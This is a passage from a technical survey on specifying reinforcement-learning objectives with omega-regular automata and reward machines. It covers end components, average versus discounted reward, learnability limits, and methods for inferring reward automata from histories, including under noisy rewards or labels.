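| serve both customers infinitely often | waiting for A, waiting for B | 2 for a step that ends a wait, 1 for any other |

Linear temporal logic can express all five. The charger objective, for example, is $\Box\Diamond\,\mathit{charger}$, "always, eventually, at the charger". The logic still cannot count in cycles, so it cannot express some omega-regular sets, such as "A gets the doughnut at every even-numbered step".

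### Why the test for finite histories fails

For values of finite histories, finitely many continuation-equivalence classes guarantee an automaton. For objectives over infinite runs, two histories are equivalent if the same infinite continuations are acceptable after both. All histories are equivalent under "visit the charger infinitely often", because a finite past doesn't affect whether a run meets the objective. The same is true of any objective that doesn't depend on a run's finite beginnings. Some of these objectives are not omega-regular, so finitely many classes do not guarantee an automaton for infinite runs.

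Take the objective "A's share of the doughnuts tends to 100%". B may still get doughnuts forever, provided that they become rarer and rarer. All finite histories fall into one class, because no finite history affects the limit, but no Rabin automaton accepts exactly the runs that meet this objective. Suppose one did. It would accept $ab\,aab\,aaab\dots$, where the stretches of $a$ keep growing. From some point on, the automaton visits only states that it visits infinitely often. After that point, take a stretch of the run that starts and ends in the same state, passes through all of those states, and contains at least one $b$. If the run repeats this stretch forever, the automaton visits the same states infinitely often and must accept again. But B gets a doughnut in every repetition, so A's share tends to a limit below 100%.

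Even when an objective is omega-regular, it may have too few classes to be the automaton's states. "Serve both customers infinitely often" has one class, but a parity automaton with one state can't recognise it. The automaton must reject a run that serves only A, so the letter $a$ must have an odd priority, and so must $b$ for the same reason. A run that alternates between them then has only odd priorities, so the automaton wrongly rejects it.

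Bouyer and colleagues found the condition missing from the test. Their condition concerns loops in a finite memory that reads the letters. After a given history, a loop is a string that returns the memory to its current state. It is winning if repeating it forever is acceptable, and losing otherwise. The memory is cycle-consistent if every endless sequence of winning loops is acceptable and every endless sequence of losing loops is not. An objective is omega-regular if and only if it has finitely many classes and some finite memory is cycle-consistent for it.

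For "serve both", a one-state memory fails because $a$ and $b$ are both losing loops but $abab\dots$ wins. The two-state memory in the table works. When it is waiting for A, its losing loops contain only $b$, so no combination of them serves A. For the 100% share, no finite memory works. Some memory state recurs infinitely often along $ab\,aab\,aaab\dots$, and we can cut the run at that state into loops that each contain a $b$. Each loop loses when repeated forever, but the run they form wins.

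### End components

The states of the product with an omega-regular automaton are again pairs $(s, q)$ of environment state and automaton state, and the same correspondence between policies holds. Whether a run satisfies the objective now depends on which pairs the agent visits infinitely often.

An end component is a set of pairs with some allowed actions at each. No allowed action can lead out of the set, and the agent can get from any pair in it to any other. With probability 1, the pairs and actions that recur forever in a run form an end component. If one of the recurring actions had a chance $p$ of leaving the set, the chance of staying through $k$ uses of that action would be at most $(1-p)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows.

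An end component is accepting if, for some Rabin pair, it contains a state from $A_i$ and none from $R_i$. An agent inside one can meet the objective with probability 1, and an agent that never settles in one fails with probability 1. The best achievable score is therefore the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. A graph search can find these components using only the list of possible transitions, and the transition probabilities are needed only to calculate the chance of reaching them.

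Le and colleagues also prove that every accepting end component contains a simple one, with a single action at each pair. If a pair has two actions, they keep one that starts a path to an accepting state, drop the other, and delete whatever the agent can no longer reach. Repeating this leaves one action at each pair. So in a finite MDP, an optimal policy for an omega-regular objective needs no memory beyond the automaton's state.

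Their running example is a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. On the road, the car can stay there or drive to the station, and from the station it can only drive back. The product has five end components. In three of them, the car stays on the road after no visit, one visit or several. In the other two, it has made more than one visit and keeps going back and forth, with or without pauses on the road. The only accepting end component is the one in which the car stays on the road after exactly one visit.

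### Rewards for the petrol station

If the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can compute all this directly. A learning agent doesn't know them, and most learning algorithms maximise rewards. The designer therefore wants a way to choose rewards, without knowing the probabilities, so that every policy that is optimal for the rewards is also optimal for the objective.

A natural score for a task that never ends is the long-run average reward,

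$$\liminf_{t \to \infty}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} r_i\right],$$

which gives the distant future as much weight as the present. For the petrol station, no Markov reward works with this score. Every acceptable run ends with the car staying on the road forever, so its average is $R(\text{road}, \text{stay}, \text{road})$. A car that never leaves the road has exactly the same average. If the acceptable policies are optimal, so is this one, and it never visits the station. Knowing the transition probabilities would not help.

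A reward machine with three states fixes the problem. Its states record whether the car has made zero, one, or more than one visit, and it gives a reward of 1 on every step while the count is one. The average reward is 1 if the car makes exactly one visit and 0 otherwise.

### A finite machine for every omega-regular objective

Le and colleagues prove in their Theorem 12 that such a machine always exists. It cannot simply give a reward of 1 whenever the agent is in an accepting end component. Suppose a robot in the room next to its charger can either wait or go to the charger and come back. The two places together form an accepting end component for "visit the charger infinitely often", so a robot that waits next door forever would receive 1 at every step without ever charging.

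The construction avoids this by prescribing a particular way to stay in the component. For now, we assume the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities.

1. Build the product and list simple accepting end components until the list covers every pair that belongs to one.
2. For each covered pair, take the first component on the list that contains it, and prescribe that component's action.
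3. Let the machine follow the automaton's state and pay 1 for every step from a covered pair, and 0 for every other step.
4. If the agent ever takes a different action at a covered pair, send the machine to a dead state that pays 0 forever.

For the robot, the only simple accepting component is "go to the charger, come back", so waiting next door ends all payment.

Every run now has a long-run average reward of 0 or 1. The average is 1 only if the agent settles in one of the listed components and follows its actions, and then the run is acceptable with probability 1. A policy's average reward is therefore at most its probability of success. Conversely, any policy can be changed to switch to the prescribed actions at the first covered pair. Successful runs reach such a pair with probability 1, so the changed policy's average reward is at least the original policy's probability of success.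 The maximum average reward therefore equals the maximum probability of success, and any policy that attains the first also attains the second.

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine has to learn them. Its state becomes a triple $(q, f, E)$, where $q$ is the automaton's state, $f$ is a flag that is up or down, and $E$ is the set of product transitions seen so far. The machine computes the components and prescribed actions as if $E$ were complete. If the agent departs from a prescribed action, the flag goes down and the reward stops. A new transition raises the flag again, because the earlier prescriptions may have been based on an incomplete $E$. $E$ can grow only finitely many times. Once it stops growing, with probability 1 it contains every outcome of every action that the agent keeps using, so any component that the machine rewards forever is a component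 of the actual product.

When the possible transitions are known, the machine has one more state than the Rabin automaton, which makes four for the petrol station. Otherwise, it may need a state for every subset of conceivable transitions. Two places, three automaton states and two actions give 24 conceivable transitions, and so up to $3 \times 2 \times 2^{24}$, or about 100 million, machine states. The agent reaches very few of these in any one environment, so software would create them only as needed. Even so, the theorem is much more useful as a proof that finite memory suffices than as a method for large problems.

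*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, a thesis from February 2026, describes reward machines as equivalent to regular expressions and unable to express objectives over infinite sequences, and prefers temporal logic partly for this reason. The description is right about the histories after which a machine gives a particular reward, since they form a regular set. It is too strong when the score is a long-run average, because the average is defined over the infinite run.

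### Machines that read only labels

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had proved an apparently opposite result in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. No reward machine that reads only labels gives the right optimal policies for "visit the charger infinitely often" in every environment, even with average reward.

To see why, consider such a machine reading an endless series of empty labels. It has finitely many states, so it ends up in a loop with some average reward $r_0$. On an endless series of "charger" labels, it ends up in a loop with average reward $r_1$, which must be larger than $r_0$ if charging is to be rewarded more than never charging. Now suppose the robot has two options. The safe one takes it past the charger once every million steps, forever. The risky one puts it at the charger permanently with probability 0.99 and breaks it otherwise.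 The safe option's average reward is very close to $r_0$, and the risky option's is about $0.99\,r_1 + 0.01\,r_0$. If visits under the safe option are rare enough, the risky option has the higher average reward, although it succeeds with probability 0.99 and the safe one with probability 1.

The machine in Theorem 12 avoids this problem because it reads environment states and actions. It recognises the million-step circuit as a simple accepting component and gives a reward of 1 at every step along it, so the safe option averages 1 and the risky one at most 0.99. A label-only machine can't do this, since after enough empty labels it cannot distinguish a long circuit from one without a charger. Alur and colleagues had left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could succeed, and Theorem 12 shows that it can. However, such a machine has to be rebuilt for each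 new building, whereas a label-only machine could be reused.

Some objectives have label-only machines. For "reach the office at some point", the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the first visit, so the expected long-run average reward equals the probability of reaching the office.

### Why discounting cannot do the same

Discounted rewards fail even for "reach the office at some point". Suppose that a shortcut gets the robot there immediately with probability 0.9 and destroys it otherwise, while a faulty door on the safe route opens with probability 0.01 at each step. The safe route succeeds with probability 1. If arrival pays 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the shortcut is worth 0.9 and the safe route

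$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times 0.99^t \times 0.01 = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 0.50.$$

Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 increases the safe route's value to about 0.91, which is just high enough. But if the door opens with probability 0.001, the route's value drops back to 0.50. For any discount factor the designer picks, the route's value will be too low if the door's opening probability is small enough.

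Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward works for this objective in all environments, even if the reward can depend on the entire history. If the reward is bounded, then after some step the remaining discounted rewards are too small to change the ranking of the options. In a slow enough environment, the safe route almost certainly looks the same up to that step as a route that leads nowhere. This is true even with unlimited memory, so the obstacle is the discounting.

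Several published translations use discounted rewards, and they are correct if the discount factor is close enough to 1. How close depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. Designers usually pick a value near 1 and hope it is close enough.

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) makes discounted rewards secondary to an objective over infinite runs. In one example, a robot patrols four corner rooms, and a loose electrical wire hangs between two of them. The robot can retrace its steps to avoid the wire, or try to fix it and break down with probability 1/5. A discounted reward for each completed round can make fixing the wire the better choice, because the shorter circuit makes up for the risk. The reward machine therefore marks as accepting a state that the robot passes in every round. The agent must first maximise the probability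 of visiting that state infinitely often, and discounted rewards only decide between policies that do this equally well. With this order of priorities, the learned policy avoided the wire. The rewards can then encode preferences, such as collecting the mail before the coffee so that the coffee stays hot.

### Learning with no deadline

The bound on QR-Max's mistakes under discounted rewards is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which one can calculate before training from the size of the problem and the required accuracy. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for the objective "never enter an unsafe state".

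A robot must choose one of two routes to use forever. One is safe, and the other carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident on each trip. If the objective is the probability of never having an accident, the safe route scores 1 and the bad route scores 0, because repeated trips on the bad route eventually cause an accident with probability 1. Yet 10,000 trial trips on the bad route pass without an accident about 99% of the time, and the learner then has no evidence about which route is safe. More trials would help with this risk but not with one a thousand times smaller, so no number of trials fixed in advance is enough for every risk. Under discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a constant reward for each safe trip, the bad route loses only about 0.01% of the return.

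Yang, Littman and Carbin showed at about the same time that PAC learning is impossible for every temporal-logic objective except those whose outcome is always known after a fixed number of steps.

Learning in the limit is still possible, and Le and colleagues give an algorithm for it. They repeatedly apply a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards to the product with their reward machine. In round $k$, the discount factor is $1 - 1/k$, the permitted error is $1/k$ and the permitted probability of failure is $1/k^2$. These failure probabilities have a finite sum, about 1.64, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. As the discount factor approaches 1, any policy with a lower long-run average falls further behind in discounted return, until the difference exceeds the permitted error. From some round on, every policy the algorithm returns is therefore optimal for the average reward,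 and so for the original objective.

Nobody can tell from the data when that round has passed, and even with the guarantee, the policy can still be bad after any given amount of training. A designer who can put a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, or accept a fixed time horizon, can get a stronger guarantee.

### Learning without resets

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) gets a much smaller machine by restricting both the environment and the objective. The environment must be communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. The objective must be an absolute liveness property, which means that an acceptable run stays acceptable when any finite history is put in front of it. "Visit the charger infinitely often" qualifies, but "visit the petrol station exactly once"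 doesn't, because the added history could contain another visit.

Under these conditions, the maximum probability of success is either 0 or 1. An agent that can succeed at all can always return to a state from which it succeeds. There is no permanently risky option of the kind that made label-only machines fail, so a reward of 1 for each accepting transition is safe.

A different difficulty then arises. The algorithm, Differential Q-learning, learns from one continuous stream of experience. It replaces the discount factor with a running estimate $\bar r$ of the average reward and moves its estimate for a state $x$ and action $a$ towards

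$$r - \bar r + \max_{a'} Q(x', a').$$

Its convergence proof requires a communicating process, and the product may not be communicating even if the environment is. For the objective "from some point on, always at the charger, or from some point on, always away from it", once the automaton has taken one alternative, it can never visit the accepting state of the other. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that resets the automaton to its starting state, with a penalty. Resetting is harmless because the objective does not depend on what happened before the last reset.

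The penalty for resetting must be high enough that resetting forever is never worthwhile. The proof sets it using the lowest long-run frequency of resets among policies that keep resetting, which again depends on the unknown environment. In practice, a penalty of 1 was enough in eight of ten test problems, while one needed 2 and another 150. The guarantee also covers only policies that depend on the current pair. If each reset involves a trip away from the charger, a policy that stays there for one step, resets, stays for two, resets, and so on keeps leaving the charger, yet earns the same long-run average as staying there forever.

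In their main experiment, Kazemi and colleagues trained agents without ever resetting the environment. For each method and problem, they drew 200 random combinations of settings and trained with each for 10 million steps. On many problems, two earlier translations to discounted reward both failed with all 200 combinations. The new method succeeded with some combinations on every problem, but far from all.

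They then allowed the earlier methods to restart the environment regularly and tuned all the settings by hand. Average learning times over five runs, in seconds, included:

| Problem | Reachable pairs | Average reward, no restarts | Translation to reachability | State-dependent discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| windy | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
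| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The new method was fastest on three of the ten problems but slower than both older methods on the two largest. The argument for using it therefore depends on tasks where the environment can't be restarted. If restarting is easy, the older methods are at least as good.

### When the best policy needs infinite memory

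A designer may want the robot to visit its charger infinitely often and also to earn the highest possible average reward. Kazemi and colleagues show that this combination can require infinite memory even with two states. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step at work and nothing at the charger. If it works for one step before charging, then two, then three, and so on, it charges infinitely often and its average reward tends to 1. A robot with finite memory that keeps returning to the charger must do so with some positive frequency $f$, so its average reward is at most $1 - f$.

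The loss can be as small as the designer likes. Working for $k$ steps between visits gives an average of $k/(k+2)$ in their example, so $k = 198$ is within 1% of the best. Their learning method adds one random bit to the machine instead of fixing $k$. The bit switches on with a small probability at each step, and the agent then receives a penalty until it makes an accepting transition. In seven test problems, all the learned policies met the omega-regular objective with probability 1. The average reward was within 0.004 of the optimum in six and 0.1 below it in the seventh.

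### Memory in games, and the converse

Omega-regular objectives never need more than finite memory in a finite MDP. Bouyer and colleagues prove a converse for a more demanding setting than an MDP. If finite memory always suffices for an objective in that setting, the objective must be omega-regular.

In the games considered here, two players move along the edges of a graph, which may be infinite. Each state belongs to one of the players, who chooses the next edge, and each edge carries a letter. One player wants the resulting infinite string to be in the objective, and the other wants to prevent this. The theorem is that an objective is omega-regular if and only if there is a single finite memory, reading only the letters, with which both players can play optimally in every such game. The forward direction is classical and holds because the state of a parity automaton for the objective can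 serve as the memory. The proof of the converse shows that a sufficient memory must be cycle-consistent and that the objective must have finitely many classes. Running the memory in parallel with the automaton of classes then gives the states of a parity automaton.

It is enough to check games in which only one player makes choices, as long as this is done for each player. The theorem fails if only one of the players is checked. For example, under the objective "the waits between charger visits eventually stay below some limit", the player who wants short waits needs no memory, but the opponent needs infinite memory to make the waits longer and longer, and the objective is not omega-regular.

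The memory an agent needs to make A's share tend to 100% depends on whether the graph is finite. In a finite MDP, it needs no memory. It goes to a part of the environment where it can serve A forever and stays there. More generally, neither player needs memory in a finite game with a mean-payoff objective, which sets a threshold for the long-run average. In an infinite graph with one central state and a loop $a^n b$ for every $n$, the agent can win by taking the loops in order, $ab$, then $aab$, then $aaab$. But with $N$ memory states it can choose at most $N$ different loops at the centre, so A's long-run share can't exceed its share in the longest of those loops, which is below 100%.

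A designer who trains one agent in a finite environment therefore cannot conclude that a finite automaton recognizes the objective just because the agent needs little memory. A mean-payoff objective is not omega-regular, even if an agent without memory performs perfectly on it in every finite test environment, so looking for a Rabin automaton would waste time. The agent doesn't need one, because an average-reward algorithm can work on the payoffs directly.

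## Learning the automaton when the rule is unknown or its events are misread

When nobody can write the rule down and the agent sees only its rewards, it has to infer the automaton from its own histories while it learns to act. The main methods are querying chosen histories, merging histories that look equivalent, and searching for the smallest machine that fits the data. With each method, the agent tries to find the continuation-equivalence classes from a limited number of histories and continuations.

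In the doughnut shop example, let $U$ be 1 when the gap is divisible by 3 and 0 otherwise. The smallest automaton then has three states. The server doesn't know this rule, but a display shows the current value of $U$ at the start and after every doughnut.

### Asking about chosen histories

Dana Angluin's $L^*$ algorithm (1987) learns a DFA from a teacher who answers two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a DFA, and the teacher either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, a string that the DFA classifies wrongly.

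The version that Gaon and Brafman describe keeps a list of access words, one for each state found so far, and a list of test words, which are continuations that separate those states. On the doughnut rule it can run like this:

1. Both lists start with only the empty string. The empty history has value 1 and $a$ has value 0, so $a$ needs its own state and becomes an access word.
2. The histories $b$ and $aa$ have value 0, like $a$, and $ab$ has value 1, like the empty history. Two states seem to be enough, so $L^*$ proposes a two-state machine.
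3. This machine predicts 1 for $bb$, because it puts $b$ in the same state as $a$, and $ab$ has value 1. The display shows 0, so $bb$ is a counterexample.
4. The continuation $b$ therefore separates $a$ from $b$. $L^*$ adds $b$ to both lists and fills in the table again.

| History | Value now | Value after one more $b$ | Same row as |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | |
| $a$ | 0 | 1 | |
| $b$ | 0 | 0 | |
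| $aa$ | 0 | 0 | $b$ |
| $ab$ | 1 | 0 | none |
| $ba$ | 1 | 0 | none |
| $bb$ | 0 | 1 | $a$ |

The top three rows are all different, and the row for every one-letter extension of an access word matches one of them, so the table gives the correct three-state machine. $L^*$ has used the values of 11 histories, all of which occur in four episodes of three doughnuts each ($aab$, $abb$, $bab$ and $bbb$).

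Access words with different rows belong to different classes, so $L^*$ never proposes more states than the smallest automaton has. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so learning an automaton with $n$ states takes at most $n - 1$ counterexamples. The algorithm makes at most on the order of $kn^2 + n \log c$ membership queries, where $k$ is the number of letters and $c$ is the length of the longest counterexample.

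A reinforcement learner has no teacher to answer its queries, so Gaon and Brafman's agent answers a membership query by trying to produce the history itself. If the environment deviates from that history, the agent tries again in a later episode. This is easy in the doughnut shop, where the server chooses every letter. In their robot world, each action has a 60% chance of working as intended, so producing a history in which ten actions all work takes about 165 attempts on average. For an equivalence query, the agent acts on the proposed automaton until a reward differs from the one the automaton predicts.

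Gaon and Brafman prove that this procedure converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if the rewarded histories form a regular language, the underlying learning algorithm converges, and the agent always tries every action with at least some minimum probability. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying until it has answered each query, but their implementation stops after a fixed number of attempts and records the history as unrewarded. This does no harm if the history is impossible, because the feasible rewarded histories still form a regular language. But it can put a wrong entry in the table when a history is possible but unlikely.

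*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* makes the queries easier to answer. Its agent gets an artificial reward for each successive label in the query, so it learns how to produce the history. If a history recorded as negative turns up later, the algorithm corrects the table. The agent learned three tasks, each requiring it to visit places in a 108-cell office grid in a set order, after about 0.2, 1.8 and 4.0 million steps. JIRP, the algorithm of Xu, Gavran and colleagues, needed about 4.5 million steps on the third task and did not find an optimal policy on the other two. The convergence theorem requires episodes of at least $2^{|S|+1}(n+1) - 1$ steps, which for this office is more than $10^{33}$. The experiments used episodes of 200 to 800 steps, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

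### Merging a tree of histories

State merging works with whatever histories the agent already has. It first arranges them in a tree with one node for every observed history, including the beginnings of longer ones. For the same four episodes, with values on the right, the tree is:

```
none          1
  a           0
    aa        0
      aab     0
    ab        1
      abb     0
  b           0
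    ba        1
      bab     0
    bb        0
      bbb     1
```

The tree is already an automaton that fits the data, but it has 11 states and gives no values for longer histories. The algorithm therefore merges nodes. When it merges two nodes, it must also merge the nodes they reach on the same letter, and no merge may join a node labeled 0 with one labeled 1. Merging $a$ with $b$ would force $aa$ to merge with $ba$, which has a different value, so $a$ and $b$ stay separate. The algorithm can merge $aa$ with $b$, $ab$ and $ba$ with the root, and $bb$ with $a$ without conflict. The result is again the correct machine.

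Without the episode $bbb$, the data would fit exactly two three-state machines. In the correct one, another $b$ leads from the state reached after $b$ to the state reached after $a$, while in the other it leads back to the same state. Both machines are as small as possible, so a preference for small machines doesn't help the agent choose between them. It needs a history on which they disagree, such as $bbb$.

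An early wrong merge can spoil everything that follows, so EDSM (evidence-driven state merging), the version that Gaon and Brafman used, prefers merges that many observed values support. They compared it with $L^*$ in a 5 × 5 grid where a robot cleans stains and picks fruit. When picking fruit earned a reward only after the robot had cleaned every stain, EDSM with R-Max came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps, while $L^*$ made little progress. When the reward required two moves to the right just before picking a fruit, $L^*$ reached the best policy after about 10 million steps, and EDSM got stuck on a worse one. $L^*$ also did much better on bandit problems, where the agent can produce any sequence of actions.

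### Solving for the smallest machine

JIRP and its successors use a constraint solver to search for the automaton. For a fixed number of states, yes-or-no variables represent statements such as "letter $\ell$ leads from state $p$ to state $q$" and "history $h$ ends in state $p$". The constraints require exactly one next state for each state and letter, and outputs that match the observed rewards. The algorithm starts with one state and adds another whenever the solver proves that no automaton of the current size fits.

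A one-state machine cannot fit the four doughnut episodes because both values occur. A two-state machine cannot fit them either, because $a$ and $b$ would have to share the state with value 0, but $aa$ and $ba$ have different values. Three states are enough. With two letters and outputs of 0 or 1, the number of ways to fill in a machine grows from 5,832 for three states to about $10^{23}$ for ten.

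Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, also do without labels. Their integer program reads raw transitions and looks for "hidden triggers", the transitions that change the machine's state. Among machines of the smallest possible size, it picks one with the fewest triggers. The agent saves an episode only if its rewards contradict the current machine, which keeps the program small. In the office grid, all the agents learned to perform optimally:

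| Task | Episodes saved | Machine states found | Total solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring coffee | 4 | 2 | 0.1 seconds |
| Bring mail | 8 | 2 | 0.6 seconds |
| Bring coffee and mail | 39 | 3.2 on average | 70 minutes |
| Visit four rooms in order | 44 | 4 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The timing of rewards can affect solving time more than the size of the automaton does. In a second environment, the agent had to cook, eat and leave. The solver took 4.4 seconds on average when each stage gave a reward or penalty, but about 18 minutes when the agent received the same total only at the end. For a longer task that included washing up, it took 154 seconds with rewards along the way. With a single reward at the end, it ran for more than 27 hours without reaching a stable solution. Intermediate rewards separate many histories, so the solver has fewer possibilities to consider.

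### What the data can determine

E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that it is NP-hard to find the smallest DFA consistent with a given list of accepted and rejected strings. So probably no algorithm is fast on every list, although solvers can handle many small cases. Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every DFA even approximately from random examples. $L^*$ avoids these results because it can choose its queries.

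Learning in the limit is much easier. The learner can list all DFAs in order of size and always guess the first one that fits the data so far. If every feasible history eventually appears, with its value, the data will eventually contradict every wrong DFA listed before the first correct one. From some point on, the guess is right about every feasible history, though nobody can tell when that point has passed. The learner needs unrewarded histories as well as rewarded ones, since a machine that accepts everything fits any list of rewarded histories.

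Gaon and Brafman observed that Q-learning tends to repeat a rewarded history once it has found one, which gives the automaton learner little new data. The agent therefore has to try different sequences of actions, as well as every action in every state.

Recorded data may never be enough to identify the rule. Suppose the previous server always handed out doughnuts in pairs, one to each customer in either order. The log then fits three rules: the gap is divisible by 3, the counts are equal, and the total number of doughnuts is even. The smallest automaton for the first rule has three states, the second rule needs infinitely many, and the third needs two. More data of the same kind would not distinguish between these rules, and the smallest automaton that fits could be wrong.

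Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for their class of partially observed processes. They construct two processes with different memory classes and a policy under which every log has the same probability in both. Like Murjani and Patel's agent that always waits, the policy never takes the action that would distinguish the two processes. So no method that uses only such logs can always recover the classes.

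Any two distinct classes do have some finite sequence of actions that separates them, and Zhang and colleagues' diagnostic tool lets the agent try it repeatedly from the same hidden state. If the agent knows the approximate average results for each class and repeats each of $d$ probes $m$ times, the probability that it picks the wrong class is at most

$$2d \exp\left(-\frac{m\Delta^2}{128\,\nu^2 d}\right),$$

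where $\Delta$ is the smallest distance between the average results of two classes and $\nu$ measures the noise. With one probe, $\Delta = 1$ and $\nu = 0.5$, the formula asks for 170 repetitions to bring the error below 1%. In their experiment, eight repetitions were enough to eliminate all observed errors. By diagnosing the hidden state before and after a step, the agent can also learn how the step changes the class.

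$L^*$ needs a weaker reset, since each query starts a new episode. Without any reset, the server could not try $bb$ from the start of an episode once it had served $a$.

In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) study a learner that observes another agent's states and policy but not its rewards, labels or memory states. They show which trajectories contain enough information to recover the reward machine, and let the learner request extensions of trajectories it has already seen.

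### When rewards are noisy

Exact methods attribute every difference in reward to a difference in history, so even slight noise can make them fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* gives the example of a miner who must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then reach a market without stepping into a trap. The reward for a delivery varies with the purity of the ore and the market price, so two deliveries with identical labels might earn 0.95 and 1, and no deterministic machine can output both. If the label sequences differ in some irrelevant way, such as an extra empty step, a machine can fit both rewards, but only by using extra states to fit the noise. On this task, JIRP kept inferring ever larger machines until it ran out of time.

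The repair is to let each transition output a probability distribution. The optimal policy depends only on the average rewards, so the learner doesn't have to recover the full distributions. It does need a known bound $\epsilon$ on the size of the noise. The solver then requires only that every observed reward $r$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the transition's output $o$:

$$|o - r| \le \epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, rewards of 0.95 and 1 can share any output from 0.9 to 1.05. A reward of 1.2 needs an output of at least 1.1, so it must come from a different transition.

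When a reward contradicts the current machine, the algorithm first tries to adjust the outputs without changing the states or transitions. If that fails, it searches for a new smallest machine. It then sets each output halfway between the lowest and highest rewards observed on that transition, which works if the noise is symmetric. An extended version uses averages for asymmetric noise.

The algorithm provably converges to the right average rewards and an optimal policy, provided that noise in one transition's rewards can't completely hide a different average on another. For example, suppose one transition's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, and another's lie between 0.1 and 0.2, with an average of 0.15. The solver might merge the two because every reward from the second transition is within 0.5 of the first's average.

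The obvious alternative is to replay each history several times and average the rewards before looking for a machine. On the mining task, averaging with 20 replays per contradiction learned more slowly than the new algorithm. In a farming task where exact histories rarely recur, averaging got stuck trying to collect even five samples of each history, while the new algorithm learned the optimal policy. All the methods did equally well without noise, so allowing for noise did little to hurt performance when there was none.

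### When the agent misreads events

Errors in the labels can be worse than errors in the rewards, because one false reading can put the memory in the wrong state for the rest of the episode. Suppose a robot's sensor detects coffee 95% of the time when the robot picks it up, and falsely detects it on 5% of other steps. If the robot accepts every reading, it has about an even chance of wrongly recording "has coffee" within 14 steps. It then goes to the office without coffee, gets no reward, and never identifies the false reading as the cause.

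Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each event is, given the sensor's reading. If the robot picks up coffee on 2% of steps, a positive reading means that it really did so with probability

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.02}{0.95 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} \approx 0.28.$$

The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each machine state, and updates it by

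$$b_{t+1}(u') = \sum_u b_t(u) \sum_{L:\, \delta(u, L) = u'} P(L \mid \text{reading}),$$

where $L$ ranges over the possible labels and $\delta$ is the machine's transition function. Starting from certainty that it has no coffee, the robot believes that it has some with probability 0.28 after one positive reading and 0.48 after two.

Each further positive reading multiplies the remaining doubt by 0.72, so the belief can take infinitely many values and is generally not a finite memory, even though the machine has only a few states. A designer can round the belief, as the 2024 version of the method did, or use it as an input to a neural network. But in the processes of Zhang and colleagues, each visible step only rearranges the hidden classes, so the belief may take only finitely many values if the agent doesn't see its rewards during the episode.

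The calculation also treats errors as independent. If the sensor always misclassifies a particular vase as a coffee machine, ten positive readings in front of it raise the belief to 96%, although they all repeat the same error.

Prob-IRM, the method of Parać and colleagues, also learns the machine. A logic-programming system minimises the length of the machine's description plus a penalty for each recorded history that the machine leaves unexplained. For instance, a description of length 12 that leaves two histories unexplained, with a penalty of 3 each, scores 18 and is preferred to one of length 20 that explains every history. The agent learns a new machine whenever its belief disagrees with how an episode ended. The method assumes that the sensor's error rates are known and that the agent always knows whether it has reached the goal.

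In grid tasks such as bringing coffee or visiting four rooms in order, agents trained with Prob-IRM performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the 2026 extension, replaces the rounded beliefs and tables with neural networks. It reports similar results in continuous environments, where Prob-IRM also did better than a recurrent network trained with PPO.

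*RM-VLM* uses beliefs because its labels come from a vision-language model, which makes mistakes. It estimates true and false positive rates for each event separately. Its machines also include physical preconditions that the task doesn't mention, which helps the agent discount readings of impossible events, such as putting down an object it never picked up.

### Neural reward machines

If the agent sees only images, it may have to learn the events as well as the automaton. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train both together. One network turns the observation into probabilities $\tilde p_j$ for a fixed number of symbols. The automaton is a set of matrices $T_j$, one per symbol, whose rows give the probabilities of the next state. The belief over automaton states is then

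$$\tilde q_t = \sum_j \tilde p_j\, (\tilde q_{t-1} T_j),$$

and another matrix predicts the reward from $\tilde q_t$. Because everything is differentiable, gradient descent can adjust all the parameters to match the observed rewards. A temperature setting pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. If two possible next states have scores of 2 and 1, the better one gets probability 0.73 at temperature 1 and more than 0.9999 at temperature 0.1, where the model behaves almost like a DFA.

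Dewidar and Umili tested this method on navigation tasks with five symbols, using either the agent's coordinates or 64 × 64 images as input. Over five runs per task, it generally earned more reward than recurrent networks. The advantage was largest on tasks that included something to avoid, probably because a violation brings an immediate penalty. Allowing 30 automaton states instead of 5 made little difference. However, Dewidar and Umili gave the model the correct number of symbols, which designers would rarely know in practice.

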